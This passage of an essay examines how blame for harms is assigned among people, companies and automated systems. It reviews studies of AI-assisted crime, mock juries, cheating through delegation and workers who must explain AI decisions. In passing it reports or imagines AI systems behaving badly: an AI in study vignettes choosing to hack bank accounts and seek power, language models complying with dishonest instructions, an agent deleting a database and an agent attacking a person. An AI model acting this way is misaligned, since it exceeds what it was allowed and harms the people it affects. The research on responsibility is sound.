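Not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Few people blamed the technicians who operated the Therac-25, the radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses, and the *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have known that anything was wrong, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose. Unlike the Airbus, the Therac-25 did not do what its designers intended.

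A crumple zone is therefore most likely when an accident is sudden and public, someone was visibly at the controls, and the machine worked to its specification. The first two conditions held in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the safety driver, whom a camera had filmed looking down. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

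Blame can also fail to reach anyone. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post, describes a framework published in the journal *Digital Society* in which moral responsibility is lost across the steps of an automated workflow, in a "responsibility cascade". *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a possible reason. An agent that assigns work has nominal authority but sees little of how the other agents reason, while the agent that does the work controls what happens but lacks the wider context. In a human organisation, a chain of command would settle who is ultimately responsible, but a group of software agents may have no equivalent.

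The same work suggests that crumple zones form where people meet the system, while a chain of agents has no internal mechanism for attributing responsibility. One failure can produce both patterns. If five programs handled the family's claim and none can explain the result, the family will blame the first person they can reach by phone. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, expects something similar with drone swarms in disaster response. Unless an organisation assigns responsibility by role, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the swarm, who may be formally responsible but have no practical chance to interrupt it.

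A manager who sets up a chain of programs is no less responsible for it when the chain gets longer, so the word "drains" is a little misleading. But other people become less able to connect the manager with the result. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" makes this worse. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at every step, while Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can give itself moral law. When a company blames a deleted database on its agent's "autonomous behaviour", it seems to have explained the failure, and nobody asks who gave the agent permission to delete things. Experiments would be needed to show whether people blame companies less when they hear such words.

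### Drivers, hackers and their software

In some of the first experiments, published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge imaginary crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. Most later studies of automated driving, including those by Franklin and colleagues in 2021 and Mei and colleagues in 2025, found that people blamed automated systems more than human drivers. These studies compared different situations, so there is probably no general answer to whether people blame machines less than humans.

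Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied software that acts on instructions in five experiments with 689 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a short story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated how much blame each deserved from 0 to 100. The two ratings did not have to add up to 100. The averages below come from groups of between 52 and 82 people.

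| What happened in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

People blamed a human more than an AI for the same action. Blame was 94 for a human who chose to hack and 74 for an AI that did so. For only asking for money, blame was 50 for a human and 26 for an AI.

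Carro and Lagnado conclude that the AI's autonomy affects the ratings. The ratings in the first two rows differ greatly, but autonomy may not be the only reason, because the person in the first row is a criminal and the person in the second has only made a careless request. The second and third rows are a cleaner comparison. In the third, the AI decides for itself to seek power and steals money to get it. This is a much more alarming kind of independence, yet the ratings are almost the same. Once the AI had chosen to commit the crime, whether it had also chosen the goal made little difference to people's ratings.

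Another of the experiments added the company that developed the AI, which had either skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. People thought the company did a great deal to cause the theft. Adding the company lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly when the user had only asked for money, but barely changed their ratings of the AI.

The last experiment is the most relevant to software components because it split the AI into a language model, which worked out the steps, and a separate tool, which carried them out. When the person had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79 points of blame, the model 70 and the person 28. The person had received 50 for doing the same thing when the AI was a single system. Total blame rose from about 124 points to 177, but the person's share fell from two-fifths to less than a sixth.

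That comparison used people recruited for different experiments, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. The gap also disappeared when the person had ordered the hacking, who got 93 with the AI in two parts and 87 with it in one. Dividing the software into more components seems to reduce blame for people who were careless or unlucky, but not for people who plainly meant harm. The manager of the benefits office was careless or unlucky, and so might be blamed less if a newspaper described a scoring model, a rules program and a notice-writing agent than if it wrote about "the office's computer".

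None of these stories changed only how the software was described while keeping its behaviour the same, so they do not directly test whether calling software an agent shields firms from blame. The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, in which people who saw a mind in an AI blamed the AI more and held the human less accountable. This supports the suspicion that a company can benefit from describing its product as a thinking colleague, though the human in such a study is not necessarily the company.

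All the stories also told participants who had done what. Nobody reading about the agent Rathbun knew whether its operator had ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh, and people may assign blame differently when they have to guess.

### Jurors who may not blame the machine

A court cannot order a program to pay, so jurors who blame one have to shift that blame to somebody else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whom they would blame instead. They gave 199 Americans, recruited as mock jurors, two of four cases each in which generative AI had helped cause an accidental harm. In one case, a scammer used a woman's TikTok videos to clone her voice and fake her kidnapping, and the scam worked because Mr V did not check the story.

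The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user of the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. They often did not pass all of that share to the company, even though the company had put the AI into use. In 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of the blame "leaked" to the victim or the user.

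The range is so wide because it depends on how one calculates leakage. Suppose a juror gives the AI 20%, the company 40%, the user 30% and the victim 10%. If the juror then divides the AI's 20% among the others in proportion to their shares, the victim's share rises to 12.5%, although the juror thinks no worse of the victim. The increase can cost the victim money. Under one American rule, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing.

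Finally, the jurors learned how the law turns percentages into payments, and some heard about a rule with a sharp threshold of this kind. An on-screen calculator showed who would pay what. Few jurors moved anyone's fault across a threshold, and those who did gave other reasons, such as a new assumption about the facts. They may have been hiding their motive or unaware of it. In either case, people's written explanations for blaming someone are weak evidence of their actual reasons.

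Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how autonomous the AI sounded, but they measured blame for the software alongside blame for its makers' side and its users. Their result adds to Elish's idea by showing that the person who takes the blame can be the person who was hurt, not just an operator.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Blame can also affect what people do beforehand. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on people who delegate to machines. In the best-known one, participants earned more money by reporting higher rolls of a die, and could have a machine report for them. They cheated more when they could give the machine a general goal, such as making more profit, than when they had to specify what it should report. Language models also carried out fully dishonest instructions much more often than human assistants did.

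These experiments measured dishonesty, not blame. Together with Carro and Lagnado's ratings, however, they suggest an unpleasant incentive to give AI vague instructions. Someone who orders an AI to steal gets 87 points of blame, while someone who tells it to make money and lets it work out how gets 50. A vague instruction makes cheating easier on one's conscience and, it seems, on one's reputation. Köbis and colleagues did not show that people were vague to avoid blame, and some participants may have just avoided thinking about what the machine would do.

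### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Interviews can show what it is like to be the last person in the chain. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for *From Tool to Agent*, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took place at the worker's workplace and lasted about 90 minutes. All the workers had used an AI system at work for at least three months.

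The doctors had few complaints about this because they made the final decision and answered for it. One radiologist said, "The human is still the gold standard." People in management treated following the system's schedule or recommendation as the default. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

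The five finance workers had to answer for decisions that an AI had made. Their banks used automated underwriting systems, which approve or refuse loans, and the workers passed the decisions on to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. All he could say was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Other workers knew of bankruptcies that had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but had few ways to get this information into the system.

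Lee and colleagues call such a worker an *explainer-of-record*. They call the general pattern an *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which the worker still has to answer for an outcome but the AI now has the authority to decide it. The workers wanted reasons they could pass on and, most of all, to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. Unlike them, the benefits office's caseworker has the formal power to reverse a suspension, but has no better explanation to give.

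This evidence comes from only five people, and all the AI systems in this role, which Lee and colleagues call arbiters, were in finance. The pattern might have as much to do with lending as with AI, since bank staff had to explain head office's refusals long before computers made those decisions. The interviews also record what the workers felt, not whom the customers blamed. A customer who asks the banker for reasons may still blame the bank. But SmarterArticles reports a similar finding from a field study of several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić described in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. Workers in that study were also expected to defend decisions they had not made.

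### The advice to name someone

One common response is to name a responsible person in advance. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who answered, 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the danger as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the panel's statement, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating agents as decision makers might be fine when little was at stake.

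This panel is evidence of what 29 informed people think. The statement combines a prediction about governance with a view about what agents are. Someone could agree because they think agents cannot be held accountable, or because they think agents make too many mistakes.

The article's advice is more useful than its poll. It tells companies to name a human who is accountable for every decision, and also to "govern the system, not the agent", so that developers and the companies that use their products share responsibility. SmarterArticles objects that these recommendations conflict, because naming a person is much easier than arranging shared responsibility, and a court or a newspaper will look for the named person first. The banker in Lee and colleagues' study was already identifiable by name, but that did not help the banker find out why the system had refused a loan.

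The objection is right about what companies are likely to do, but a company can follow both pieces of advice if it names the right person. In the benefits office, that would be someone who can change the threshold, order a check of old addresses and switch the rules program off. If the office names the caseworker instead, it will create a moral crumple zone by assigning responsibility in writing to someone with little control over the program.

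### When blame is misplaced

These studies cannot show that people misplace blame, because that judgment requires a separate account of where blame belongs. If a survey finds that 36% of jurors blame an AI, someone who thinks that software can deserve blame could say that the other 64% missed something.

Elish has such an account, because she defines a moral crumple zone partly by how little control the person had. On another account, one could reach a different verdict on Flight 447 by arguing that the responsibility a captain accepts with the job includes whatever the autopilot hands back. That is plausible as a claim about the captain's duties, but much less plausible as a reason to blame a junior pilot whose warnings stopped when he did the wrong thing and sounded when he did the right one. On either account, blaming the crew would not excuse Airbus for the tubes.

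It is also not entirely clear what participants meant by "blame". In Carro and Lagnado's first experiment, which used only the story of the person who asks for money, participants gave the AI 80 for causing the theft and 78 for blame, and gave the user 42 and 45. These scores are so close that many participants may have used "blame" to mean little more than "cause". But in the story where the person orders the hacking, they gave the AI 62 as a cause and only 47 for blame, so people did distinguish the two when the software was just carrying out the person's order.

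Experiments are better at testing what people blame others for than whether that blame is fair. If resentment is a response to ill will, as Strawson argued, people should blame someone who orders a theft far more than someone who carelessly causes one, and they do. Matthias's responsibility gap is harder to test. When no human had chosen the crime, participants gave most of the blame to the AI. People therefore fill such gaps, but this doesn't settle whether it was fair to blame the AI.

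The clearest predictions come from the view that blame exists to improve future behaviour and from Floridi's hope that people will restrain one another if they all expect to be held fully responsible. An office with several branches could send complaints about wrongful suspensions to the caseworkers in some branches, to the managers in others and to everyone involved in the rest, then count how many entitled families lost their money over the following year. If the number fell only where the managers received the complaints, anyone who values blame for its results would have a good reason to stop directing it at caseworkers.
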